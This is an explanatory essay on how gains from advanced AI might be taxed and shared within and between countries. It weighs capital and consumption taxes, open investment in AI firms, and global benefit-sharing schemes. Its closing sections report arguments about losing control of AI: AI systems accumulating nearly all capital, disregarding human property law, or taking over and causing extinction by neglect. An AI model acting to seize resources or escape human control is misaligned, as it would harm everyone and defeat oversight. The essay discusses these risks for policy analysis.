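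The blogger Zvi is more optimistic about this problem in *Dos Capital*, his reply to the essay. He thinks the main powers could tax capital worldwide if they wanted to, by restricting its movement and forcing weaker countries to comply. Both views are plausible, but they apply at different times. The United States, China and the European Union could probably force a small haven to cooperate today, but they might not be able to once it had more robots than they did.

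### Why land and natural resources would not be enough

Nobody can move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. A tax on land and other natural resources would therefore avoid both capital flight and lost investment.

A tax on natural resources could not raise much, because their owners receive only about 5% of world income. Governments cannot collect more than the resources earn, since nobody would want to own an acre that earns $100 a year and is taxed $110. Including city land would raise the limit, but people pay for it mainly to be near other people and businesses, and these could eventually move.

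Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to approach 100% one day, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Until then, a 100% tax on income from natural resources would leave about 95% of all income as unequally distributed as before.

### Taxing consumption first and AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that governments should mainly tax consumption while people still consume most of what machines produce. They would shift to taxing mainly capital only if AI systems began to use much of the output themselves.

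Both stages would be hard on present tax systems, which rely heavily on wages. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when the capital share is 40%. When the capital share reaches 90%, the limit is 9.5%.

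A steady consumption tax has the advantage of leaving the reward for saving unchanged. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. With a 100% consumption tax, $2 buys $1 worth of goods, so she can buy $50 worth now or $55 worth next year. Waiting still earns her 10%. If the government taxes investment income at 50% instead, she can buy $100 worth now or $105 worth next year. Waiting earns her only 5%, so she may save less.

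The consumption tax in this example has the same effect as taking half the wealth she already had. She cannot avoid it by postponing her spending, as long as the rate stays the same. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a government could make everyone's consumption almost equal, without discouraging investment, by setting an extremely high rate and paying out the revenue equally.

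Real governments could not go nearly that far, because people would evade the tax or produce more at home. For comparison, the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its present taxes. Once the consumption tax reaches its practical limit, the model also allows a modest tax on the normal return to capital, which does little damage to saving and can still reduce inequality.

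Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily at both stages. Rents are super profits and any other income that owners don't need as a reason to invest, such as income from unimproved land or radio spectrum. The main difficulty is recognising rents, because a drug company's huge profit on one medicine may only make up for its losses on ten others that failed, and taxing that profit as a rent would discourage the next attempt.

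A consumption tax collects very little from wealth that nobody spends. This would be a serious problem if AI systems owned property and pursued their own goals. The same problem could arise if a few people owned the AI industry, already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest. Some rich people already behave a little like this. In a June 2026 interview, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its wealth as dividends for him to spend, but he prefers to let it grow and build data centres.

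Korinek and Lockwood treat this second stage as a harvesting problem. A single AI entity owns all the capital, uses part of the output for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. The government takes a fixed percentage of what the entity would reinvest, and people live on the proceeds. A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4% a year.

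The 4% tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not just the profit. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year after the AI's own spending, the government takes $4.80, nearly a quarter of the gain, and $115.20 stays invested. The best rate rises to about 11% if people care more about keeping their consumption even over time. At that rate, they receive about $13 in the first year, but the capital grows by 7% a year instead of 15%. After about 14 years, the yearly payment would be larger under the 4% rate.

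| Stage | Who uses most of the output | Main tax | Role of a tax on the normal return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | People | Wages | Supporting |
| Machines do most of the work | People | Consumption | Supporting, where consumption taxes reach their limit |
| AI systems also absorb much of the output | AI systems | AI capital | Main source of revenue |

The best capital tax differs between the two stages. In the first, a consumption tax reaches the owners' wealth whenever they spend it, so there is little need to discourage their saving. In the second, much of the wealth never goes to human consumption, so the government has to tax it before the AI reinvests it. The model assumes that the AI entity reinvests the same fraction whatever the tax rate. The 4% figure would be meaningless if a real system could hide its capital or refuse to pay.

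Similar reasoning applies to taxes on robots and computing power. In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's robot cleaning service or chatbot subscription, but not a factory's robots or a developer's chips, because taxing those would make production more expensive. In the second stage, the robots and chips that AI systems own would become the main things to tax.

The two pairs of writers disagree less than their main proposals suggest. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, need not discourage saving in an automated economy. They object that ownership would still become concentrated as long as large investors earned higher returns than small ones. They want to spread ownership as well as spending, because owning the machines brings power.

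Trammell later suggested a way to do some of both. In the interview with Patel, he said the government could raise money through a broad tax, buy shares in companies such as Anthropic and give them to everyone. This would be a form of universal basic capital that doesn't require seizing shares from any particular company.

### Who would pay while people still work

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying much of a capital tax. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they cannot get it, they spend their money instead of investing it. Firms then have fewer machines, which makes each worker less productive and lowers wages.

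A tax on capital can leave workers worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Suppose an economy produces $100, with $70 going to workers under the Cobb-Douglas formula. Savers insist on a 4% return after tax, and machines lose 6% of their value each year. If the government taxes investment income at 50%, machines have to earn 8% before tax. In the long run, the number of machines falls by 38%, output falls to about $87 and wages fall to about $61. The tax raises about $7.40. Even if the government gave all of it to workers, they would have about $68, less than the $70 they had before the tax.

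A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their machines abroad, but it would not solve the problem. Owners could still save less, and then nobody would build the machines those savings would have funded.

The result depends on savers refusing any return below 4%. Albrecht considers this a reasonable long-run benchmark but says it could be wrong. Existing machines also remain when a tax begins, so owners would pay more of the tax in the early years.

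He thinks the tax would also fail under full automation, but the argument is weaker there. Owners can pass the tax on to workers only if having fewer machines makes each remaining machine earn more. That happens when machines need workers, because each remaining machine then has more workers to run it. If robots can build and run everything, a robot factory may earn about the same however many others there are. Its owner could not recover the tax by building fewer factories, and there would be hardly any wages left to cut.

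A heavy capital tax in the 2030s could therefore hurt people who still had jobs, while the same tax after full automation would fall mainly on owners. Albrecht notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for the first stage.

### What the tax would cost in growth

Trammell and Patel admit that their tax would harm growth more than capital taxes do today. At present, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology, so a fall in saving makes a country poorer but does not permanently slow its growth. If machines could build more machines without workers, growth would depend directly on how much people reinvested.

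In the harvesting example, capital would grow by 20% a year without a tax and about 15% with one. After 25 years, it would be 95 times its original size without the tax and 34 times with it. Someone who owned nothing would be much better off with a share of the smaller economy than with no share of the larger one. But the gap between the two economies would keep widening, and people born a century later might wish their ancestors had taxed less.

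The government could recover some of the lost growth by investing the revenue, or by giving people shares instead of cash. This would work less well if large investors really do earn higher returns than everyone else, because the money would then grow more slowly after it was transferred. Zvi adds that although a robot may not need a reward to work hard, the people or AI systems directing it would still choose different projects if the government took most of the gains.

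### Whether the same families would stay rich

Large fortunes have often disappeared within a few generations because new entrepreneurs overtook old families, heirs wasted their money, or wars and revolutions destroyed it. If this continued, the richest families of the 2030s would not own everything a century later, even without a tax.

Trammell and Patel expect much of this turnover to end. Today, a founder with little money can become a billionaire by starting a successful company. If AI systems start the companies, those new fortunes will go to whoever owns the AI. An heir who wastes a fortune could never earn it back by working, and families would have a strong reason to put their wealth into trusts that limit what each generation can spend.

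Dividing a fortune among children would reduce inequality only if the fortune grew slowly. With four children in each generation and thirty years between generations, a fortune has to grow by about 4.7% a year for each child to be as rich as the parent. At 10%, each child would be more than four times as rich. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines that artificial wombs and robot nannies might let a billionaire have thousands of children. He doubts that this would solve the problem, because other billionaires would choose not to have that many.

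Alexander, replying to an earlier essay with a similar argument, thinks voters are more likely to intervene. People who tolerate great wealth today because the economy needs investors may be less patient with immortal, unemployed billionaires. He adds that the largest gaps could be between generations. If investments multiplied a thousandfold in the first year after superintelligence, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million by the end of that year. People born later, after returns had fallen, could never catch up.

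The prediction of permanent fortunes also depends on a very stable world, in which property rights survive for generations even though nearly everyone has a reason to change them. Trammell and Patel make this a condition of their argument and say that AI might be used to create such stability. During the transition, turnover in wealth could be unusually high, because nobody knows which companies will end up owning the most valuable machines.

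### Whether inequality matters if everyone is rich

Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, this time naming Trammell and Patel's essay among the sources of Silicon Valley's fear of a "permanent underclass". He jokes that the losers might at worst own a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei has pledged 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate than himself. Alexander considers a future in which a few rich people own everything much less likely than either human extinction or plenty for all.

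Zvi argues the same side more seriously. He would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies. By his account, Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone else could have $10 million a year. Zvi also cites a recent review in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality does not necessarily mean worse well-being or mental health. But no country in history has had an income Gini coefficient close to 0.95, so studies of existing societies offer little evidence about inequality that extreme.

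Even in a very rich world, people without wages or capital would need transfers, but a small tax could pay for them. Owners of natural resources received 5% of world output in 2025. If governments had collected all of it, they could have paid each of the world's eight billion people about $740. In an economy 34 times as large, the same share of output would provide about $25,000 per person a year.

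How large the tax needs to be therefore depends on its purpose. A resource tax or a modest consumption tax might be enough to keep everyone comfortable, but either would do little to stop a few families from owning nearly all the machines, which a progressive capital tax is meant to prevent.

Zvi accepts one strong argument for caring about that problem, that great wealth soon becomes power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to believe that technology billionaires did not buy political influence but has changed his mind. The poorer family in the earlier example could live very well on its $51 million, but the richer one would have about 2,700 times as much to spend on lawyers, land and elections, including elections about whether to keep the tax.

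## Sharing the gains between countries

Even if every country taxed capital, governments would have to decide how much of the money to send abroad. A national fund like the one Sanders proposes would send none, so an American fund would serve only about 4% of the world's people. The rest would have no claim on it, even if machines owned by American companies had replaced them at work.

This would matter less if poor countries could become rich on their own, as several have done since the Second World War. Full automation would probably prevent others from doing so in the same way.

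### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, according to Trammell and Patel. Rich countries needed new inventions to grow, while poor countries had many workers and few machines, so they could grow by importing existing equipment and methods if they had adequate schools and institutions.

The Cobb-Douglas formula shows why investors have good reason to put capital in poorer countries. Suppose one country has $100,000 of capital per worker, another has $10,000, and both use the same technology. If capital receives 30% of income, an extra dollar of machinery earns about five times as much in the poorer country. The poorer country also produces about half as much per worker, although it has only a tenth as much capital per worker.

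Now suppose that machines need no workers. A robot factory earns roughly the same in both countries, so a large workforce no longer attracts investment. People's incomes depend on how much capital they own, and people in the richer country own ten times as much. If both countries save the same fraction of their income, the gap stays at ten to one.

Trammell and Patel take this argument from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from half a century of joining the world economy. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to reduce the need for labour, which many poor countries sell, and for natural resources, which many of the others sell. They also expect a few firms to take most of the profit, which would mainly benefit rich countries.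 Trammell and Patel predict from this that inequality will grow between countries as well as within them.

An American company might still build robot factories in Malawi. Malawi's output would rise, but the profits would go to the company's owners. The government could tax those profits, but not heavily, because a company that needed no local workers could easily build its next factory somewhere else.

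Countries with valuable natural resources have better prospects. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would not be rich compared with everyone else even if they owned all of them. Foreigners also own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

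Poor countries could fall behind in this way and still become better off than they are now. AI might give a village without a doctor good medical advice for almost nothing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 model. They accept that if markets spread AI's benefits quickly enough, special efforts to share them might be unnecessary. That is plausible for advice and software but less so for income, because people who have lost their wages need money for food and rent, however cheap software becomes.

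### Shares for anyone who can buy them

People in other countries could receive part of the profits from advanced AI if they owned part of the companies that build it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes opening these companies to investors from everywhere. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task.) The companies would remain private businesses under the laws of their home country. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", taken further, and says he is not putting it forward with great conviction.

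His main example is an American company with three classes of share, which earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone anywhere might buy the one-vote shares, while the company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that had joined an agreement on responsible AI. It might also keep some of the 1,000-vote shares for its founders. Foreign governments, even rivals such as China, could invest too, up to perhaps 20% of the company per country.

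Shares of this kind can spread profit much more widely than control. If the company issued a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, owners of the 1,000-vote shares would receive 0.1% of the profit and have half the votes. Bostrom would like profit and control to both be widely spread, but his model does not require it. Anthropic already resembles his example, since foreigners can buy its stock while its co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes.

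### Protecting foreign owners from seizure

The more valuable such a company became, the more tempted its home government would be to seize it. Bostrom thinks AI companies could be easier targets than arms manufacturers because they employ few voters for their size and the public may blame them for unemployment. Even without seizing a company, the United States can block foreign investment in it on security grounds or limit foreign shareholders' votes.

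Bostrom wants the government to promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that a seizure would not capture everything. Rich and powerful people in many countries, including America, would own shares and would oppose a seizure because they would lose money.

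He also suggests that foreign governments could hold keys to the data centres. For example, nine governments might each have a key, and the computers would run only while at least four of them kept sending approval. At least six governments would then have to withhold approval to shut the company down. Investors might find this reassuring, but an American government that relied on the same computers for its defence would be very unlikely to agree.

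The promises have a drawback for everyone who isn't a shareholder. A treaty against nationalisation and punitive taxes would presumably forbid Sanders's plan to take half of each company, and investors might claim that it also forbade a steep tax on capital. Bostrom does expect governments to collect ordinary taxes from the companies and their shareholders, which would spread some of the profit to people who own no stock. But if wages collapsed, governments might need much more money than ordinary taxes bring in, and a treaty signed years earlier could stop them from raising it.

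### People with nothing to invest

Bostrom argues that open investment would be more equal than nationalisation by the United States. If the American government owned all advanced AI and shared it equally among its citizens, the worldwide Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership.

That estimate is probably too low. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient well above 0.9 within the United States alone, and in much of the world even fewer people own stock, so the worldwide figure could be close to 0.96 too. The poorest half of humanity would receive almost nothing from either arrangement. Bostrom's argument about geography is better, because under his model Indian or Brazilian investors could own part of the company and their governments could tax the dividends.

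For people too poor to invest, he suggests that governments, sovereign wealth funds, religious organisations or charities could buy shares and let the beneficiaries decide how to vote them. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, so buying 1% of it for the world's poorest billion people would have cost $15 billion, or $15 per person. If the company became ten times as valuable and the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would receive $6 a year. On the same assumptions, even owning the whole company would bring each person only $600 a year.

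Bostrom adds that generosity might be enough if AI made its owners almost unimaginably rich, because one of them could provide for everybody by giving away 0.1%. Paying eight billion people $1,000 a year from 0.1% of AI profits would require annual profits of $8 quadrillion, about 68 times the world's GDP in 2025. He also warns that people who are generous now might behave differently after such an upheaval.

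### Sharing computing power, models or money

Dennis and colleagues examine what governments and companies could share with people who own no part of the industry. They call this international benefit sharing, and it can mean giving other countries the resources to develop AI, access to finished systems, or money.

Computing power would help countries build AI systems for their own languages, farms and clinics, and depend less on foreign developers. Governments could pool computers for researchers from many countries, or pay for time on commercial data centres. But a recipient could also use the computers to develop a system that helps people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. And if more developers could compete to build the most advanced systems, they might feel more pressure to skip safety tests.

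A donor can reduce these risks by lending time in a data centre instead of giving away chips. The company running the data centre could check whether a customer was training a dangerous model and, if so, cut them off. But computing power is of little use without electricity, data and engineers. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

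Countries that have access to finished models don't have to pay to develop their own. But in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, and the yearly total of $240 was at least a fifth of an average person's yearly income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

The security risk depends on how developers provide the model. If they keep it on their own computers, they can refuse dangerous requests and block people who misuse it. If they publish it for anyone to download, it becomes cheaper and easier to adapt, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Keeping the model in-house is safer, but it gives the developer's government power over other countries. A country whose hospitals relied on an American or Chinese model might have to accept policies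 it disliked to keep using the model. Dennis and colleagues regard such coercion as a serious risk of benefit sharing.

Sharing money doesn't give anyone access to a dangerous model, although a government could spend it on chips or weapons. Money is also the most flexible form of help, because people can use it for whatever they need. But it is hard to decide whom to pay. Paying individuals directly would let outsiders decide how a country distributes a large part of its income, while money paid to governments might never reach the people who need it.

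Dennis and colleagues also describe an international fund that would buy shares throughout the AI industry and pay the dividends abroad. It would offer people abroad the same kind of insurance as a national fund of AI shares.

Computing power and cheap models could help people a great deal while they still have jobs, by making them more productive. Once machines do the work, only money directly replaces lost wages.

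### What 1% of AI profits would pay

Suppose AI companies together made $10 trillion a year in profit, about 8.5% of the world's GDP in 2025. The table shows what different shares of that profit would provide.

| Share of the profit | Total | If eight billion people share it | If only the poorest billion do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $12.50 each | $100 each |
| 5% | $500 billion | $62.50 each | $500 each |
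| 10% | $1 trillion | $125 each | $1,000 each |
| 30% | $3 trillion | $375 each | $3,000 each |

Paying only the poorest billion people instead of everyone would raise each payment from $12.50 to $100. For someone living on two or three dollars a day, that raises the payment from less than a week's income to more than a month's. But it would exclude people like a call-centre worker in Manila who has lost her job to a chatbot, because she was never among the poorest billion. That could be reasonable for a fund meant to relieve poverty, but a fund meant to replace wages would need far more than 1%.

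### Getting governments to pay

No international body can tax an American company, but Dennis and colleagues argue that none needs to, because the countries where AI companies are based could tax those companies' profits and increase foreign aid.

The record on past promises of aid is not encouraging. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries gave more than that. If the United States met the target, it would give about $210 billion a year, twice as much as the 1% in the example. Rich countries could therefore already transfer such sums if their voters supported it. Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a worldwide tax on capital.

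Growth could make up for some of this lack of generosity. If the American economy became ten times as large, 0.7% of it would be $2.1 trillion, or $2,100 for each of the poorest billion people. Governments may also give for selfish reasons, such as winning allies or customers for their companies, but such aid tends to go to useful partners and not necessarily to the poorest people. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread.

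Export controls are a further obstacle to sharing chips or models. The United States, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, restricts sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A government is unlikely to give other countries technology that it forbids companies to sell to them. The controls would probably become stricter as AI became more important to armies. Under Bostrom's model, foreign shareholders might receive dividends from a company while their countries were barred from buying its best products.

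Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with things that pose little danger, such as internet cables and AI tools for particular jobs in medicine or farming. Both would be useful soon, and countries would need the cables for almost any later scheme. But neither the cables nor the tools would give people an income after full automation.

### Pledges and the Windfall Trust

By early 2025, when Dennis and colleagues published their paper, governments and companies had made some pledges to share the benefits of AI. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China named shared benefits as one of its main principles and promised to help poorer countries with AI infrastructure and services. That same year, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI projects in Africa. In 2024, an American-led partnership pledged $100 million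 for training and access to AI in developing countries.

Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned a larger project, a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya that included support for local developers. None of these commitments entitles anyone to a share of AI profits. Divided among the world's poorest billion people, $100 million would be ten cents each. Dennis and colleagues concluded that none of the projects they found was large or inclusive enough to be a global scheme.

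The Windfall Trust comes closer to a plan for paying everyone. It grew out of the Future of Life Institute's work on a worldwide income floor. Its founding researcher, Anna Yelizarova, described it in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*.

In an early plan, the trust's planners estimated that setting up the legal structure would cost around $100,000, excluding any money to give away and assuming that lawyers and others worked for free. They expected a prototype to take a year and a more sophisticated version to take more than five. They considered a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company and a waqf, a permanent endowment under Islamic law. They hoped to have a way to pay a worldwide basic income even if no AI company ever earned a windfall.

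Cheng, who writes for the trust, says it is now a nonprofit that publishes articles, a newsletter and essays by experts on the economic effects of AI. In one of these essays, *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and says planning should start now. The research could save time if a government or company decided to pay such a dividend, but someone would still have to provide the money.

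## The argument that keeping control matters more than dividing profits

All the proposals for sharing the gains assume that people keep control of the machines. The control-first argument is that keeping control matters much more than how the gains are divided.

People who make the argument can mean any of three things:

- If people lose control, there will be nothing to divide.
- Losing control would be a much greater loss than dividing the gains badly.
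- A system that truly served people would also work out a good division, so nobody needs to solve that problem separately.

The evidence for one of these claims is often no help to the others, so it is worth taking them apart.

### Nothing to divide

Zvi agrees with Trammell and Patel that inequality would grow without limit in the world they describe. He doubts that such a world could exist. He lists several things that their essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, needs but mostly leaves unsaid:

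- The world remains a place where humans can live.
- Humans, and not AI systems, continue to own most of the capital.
- They still make sensible investment decisions when machines can outthink them.
- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, even if one person owns a galaxy.
- A human government can still collect taxes.

The assumption about ownership is especially fragile. If the law lets AI systems own property, Zvi expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. If they started with 1% of all capital and earned 15% a year while humans earned 10%, with all returns reinvested, they would own about 46% after a century and almost 99% after two. If the law forbids them to own anything, they will find it hard to trade, and by then the economy will depend on their trading.

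Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the control problem, who thinks a superintelligence would care about human property law as much as the sea would care about a card with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes several ways an AI system that had taken over could cause human extinction by accident. It might put all energy and materials into a product people don't need. It might supply nearly everything they do need but neglect one essential, such as fresh water or breathable air. It might also run the economy well for decades and then stop working, after people had forgotten how to manage without it. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, and they cite Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for the view that people must therefore get the system's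 goals right on the first critical try.

The risk of losing control makes plans for dividing the gains less valuable, but only in proportion to that risk. If people have an 80% chance of keeping control, a plan that would be worth $100 if they succeed is worth $80 now. If the chance is 10%, the plan is worth $10. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so it makes sense for them to ignore how the gains would be divided. Someone who thinks people will probably keep control needs a further reason to ignore it, beyond the fact that people can't share in the gains if they are dead.

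### Leaving the division to a benevolent system

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a future superintelligence called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act on the wishes they had in common. He hoped this would remove a reason to fight over who programmed the system, since the programmers' own wishes would get no special weight. Such a system could presumably decide how to share a few trillion dollars, and it would be surprising if it left billions of people destitute.

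A company could, however, keep control of a superintelligence without making it benevolent. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, quotes a definition of alignment as the technical work of making an AI system's goals "conform to what its designers want it to do". By that definition, a company would have completely solved alignment if it built a system that faithfully made its shareholders as rich as possible. To get Yudkowsky's system instead, the people who paid for the superintelligence would have to give up the right to command it.

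A benevolent system would also need a rule for weighing people's interests against each other. Growiec and Prettner compare three familiar ones. A system that maximized average consumption could leave one person with nearly all of it. One designed only to help the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. One that maximized total welfare might favor an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. Growiec and Prettner conclude that many people could do badly even if the system's goals were broadly right. Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to spare programmers this choice, but rich and poor people might still disagree about redistribution however long they reflected.

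The promise of a benevolent superintelligence also doesn't help people who lose their wages before it arrives. Less capable systems could replace many workers years earlier, and human governments would have to decide what to do for those workers.

### Comparing the two losses

The claim that losing control would be much worse than a bad division is the most useful of the three, because it allows a rough calculation. We can measure the value of someone's life as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their consumption to subsistence, the least a person needs to survive. Each doubling of consumption then adds about 0.7. Life at subsistence counts as zero, and so does extinction.

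Suppose people now consume 10 times subsistence, which gives a value of 2.3. Superintelligence then multiplies output by 1,000 while the population stays the same. An equal share would be 10,000 times subsistence, worth 9.2. Half that share would be worth 8.5, and a hundredth of it 4.6.

Now suppose that people have an 80% chance of keeping control and will die out otherwise. The prospect of an equal share is worth 80% of 9.2, or about 7.4, and the prospect of half a share is worth about 6.8. An equal share with a 74% chance of control would also be worth 6.8. Losing half of one's share is therefore as bad as lowering the chance of keeping control by 6 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

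| Part of an equal share | Consumption as a multiple of subsistence | Value if people keep control | Equivalent loss in the chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10,000 | 9.2 | None |
| Nine tenths | 9,000 | 9.1 | 1 point |
| Half | 5,000 | 8.5 | 6 points |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 6.9 | 20 points |
| A hundredth | 100 | 4.6 | 40 points |
| A thousandth | 10 | 2.3 | 60 points |
| A ten-thousandth | 1 | 0 | 80 points |

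The control-first argument is right for ordinary political disagreements about profits, which belong near the top of the table. If a tax on someone's income rises from 20% to 30%, the loss to them is equivalent to about a 1-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing control. A policy that cut that risk from 20% to 18% would therefore help them more than cancelling the tax rise.

This argument is much weaker for people who get almost nothing. In a world a thousand times as rich, someone with a thousandth of an equal share would live as people do now, and the loss would be equivalent to 60 points. With a ten-thousandth, they would be on the edge of starvation, which counts as no better than extinction on this scale.

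The winners' extra wealth would hardly compensate for this. If 99% of people each got a hundredth of an equal share and the other 1% split the rest, each winner would have about 99 times an equal share. Yet the average value of a life would be only 4.7, barely more than the losers' 4.6. The bad division would be equivalent to a loss of 39 points for the whole population.

The 80% chance of keeping control is an assumption, and the incidents of 2026 bear on how realistic it is. The division matters more if people are more likely to keep control. If the chance were 95%, receiving half a share would mean a loss of 7 points, and receiving a hundredth would mean a loss of 48. If it were only 20%, the losses would be 1.5 and 10 points.

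### How much the scale matters

These results depend heavily on how much an extra dollar helps someone who is already rich. The next table compares the logarithm with two alternatives. One counts every dollar above subsistence equally. The other is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. All three assign zero to both subsistence and extinction, and the chance of keeping control is again 80%.

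| How value rises with consumption | Cost of getting half a share | Cost of a hundredth | Cost of a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 40 points | 79 points | 80 points |
| Logarithm | 6 points | 40 points | 60 points |
| Levels off (1 − 1/c) | Under 0.01 points | 0.8 points | 8 points |

If every dollar counted equally, a person who got a hundredth of a share would lose almost as much as if everyone died, and the control-first argument would fail. Hardly anyone values their own money this way, since few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it.

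Growiec and Prettner also measure consumption against subsistence and count death as zero. They prefer a scale that levels off, because most estimates of people's attitudes to risk support one. On such a scale, control matters far more than division for anyone who is reasonably comfortable. Even a person who got a thousandth of a share would lose only the equivalent of 8 points. But the loss rises to 80 points if people fall to subsistence, whichever scale one uses. Someone arguing for control first can therefore fairly safely dismiss inequality between comfortable people, but not destitution.

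### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to use it before stopping.

Jones starts from the value that Americans place on their lives. Official estimates imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, people should continue with AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, when the growth from another year no longer makes up for the risk.

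On a logarithmic scale, the value of life rises so slowly that people would continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. On a scale that levels off, with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, they would stop after 4.5 years, only 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, then on either scale they should never start. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

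In a second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. A coefficient of 1.01 gives almost the same results as the logarithm, and with higher coefficients value levels off sooner.

| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption immediately | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
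|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth isn't worth more than a 7.1% risk of extinction. This supports the control-first argument, because if unlimited money can't justify a 10% risk, a somewhat larger share of the money can't either. Longer lives can justify much more risk, because they don't lose their value as people get richer, and halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

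Jones's figure for the value of life also suggests that the worked comparison gave too much weight to money. In that comparison, a year of present life was worth 2.3 years of consumption, well below Jones's six. With his figure and a logarithmic scale, someone who got half a share would lose 4 points instead of 6, and someone who got a hundredth would lose 29 instead of 40. Exclusion would still be a very large loss, but a smaller one relative to losing control.

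### Who takes the risk and who gets the reward

Everyone in Jones's model consumes the same amount, so everyone who takes the risk also gets the reward. In reality, extinction would kill people who owned no AI stock along with those who owned a lot. For someone whose income and health would not improve, no risk of extinction would be worth taking, however large the average gain.

In the worked comparison, an 80% chance of about a 560th of an equal share is worth the same as present life, which is valued at 2.3. An 80% chance of a hundredth of an equal share is worth 3.7, so the gamble would be good for someone who expected that much. An 80% chance of a thousandth is worth only 1.8, and a person who expected so little would be better off if nobody built a superintelligence.

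Jones notes that poor people could reasonably accept more risk than rich people, because additional consumption does them more good. But this applies only if they receive some of the gains. A government therefore can't decide how much risk its citizens should take without some idea of how it will share those gains, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to settle control before division.

The case for moving fast has the same difficulty. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose someone has 40 years left but would live another 1,000 with the medicine superintelligence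 made possible. Developing it would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing them immediately was below 96%.

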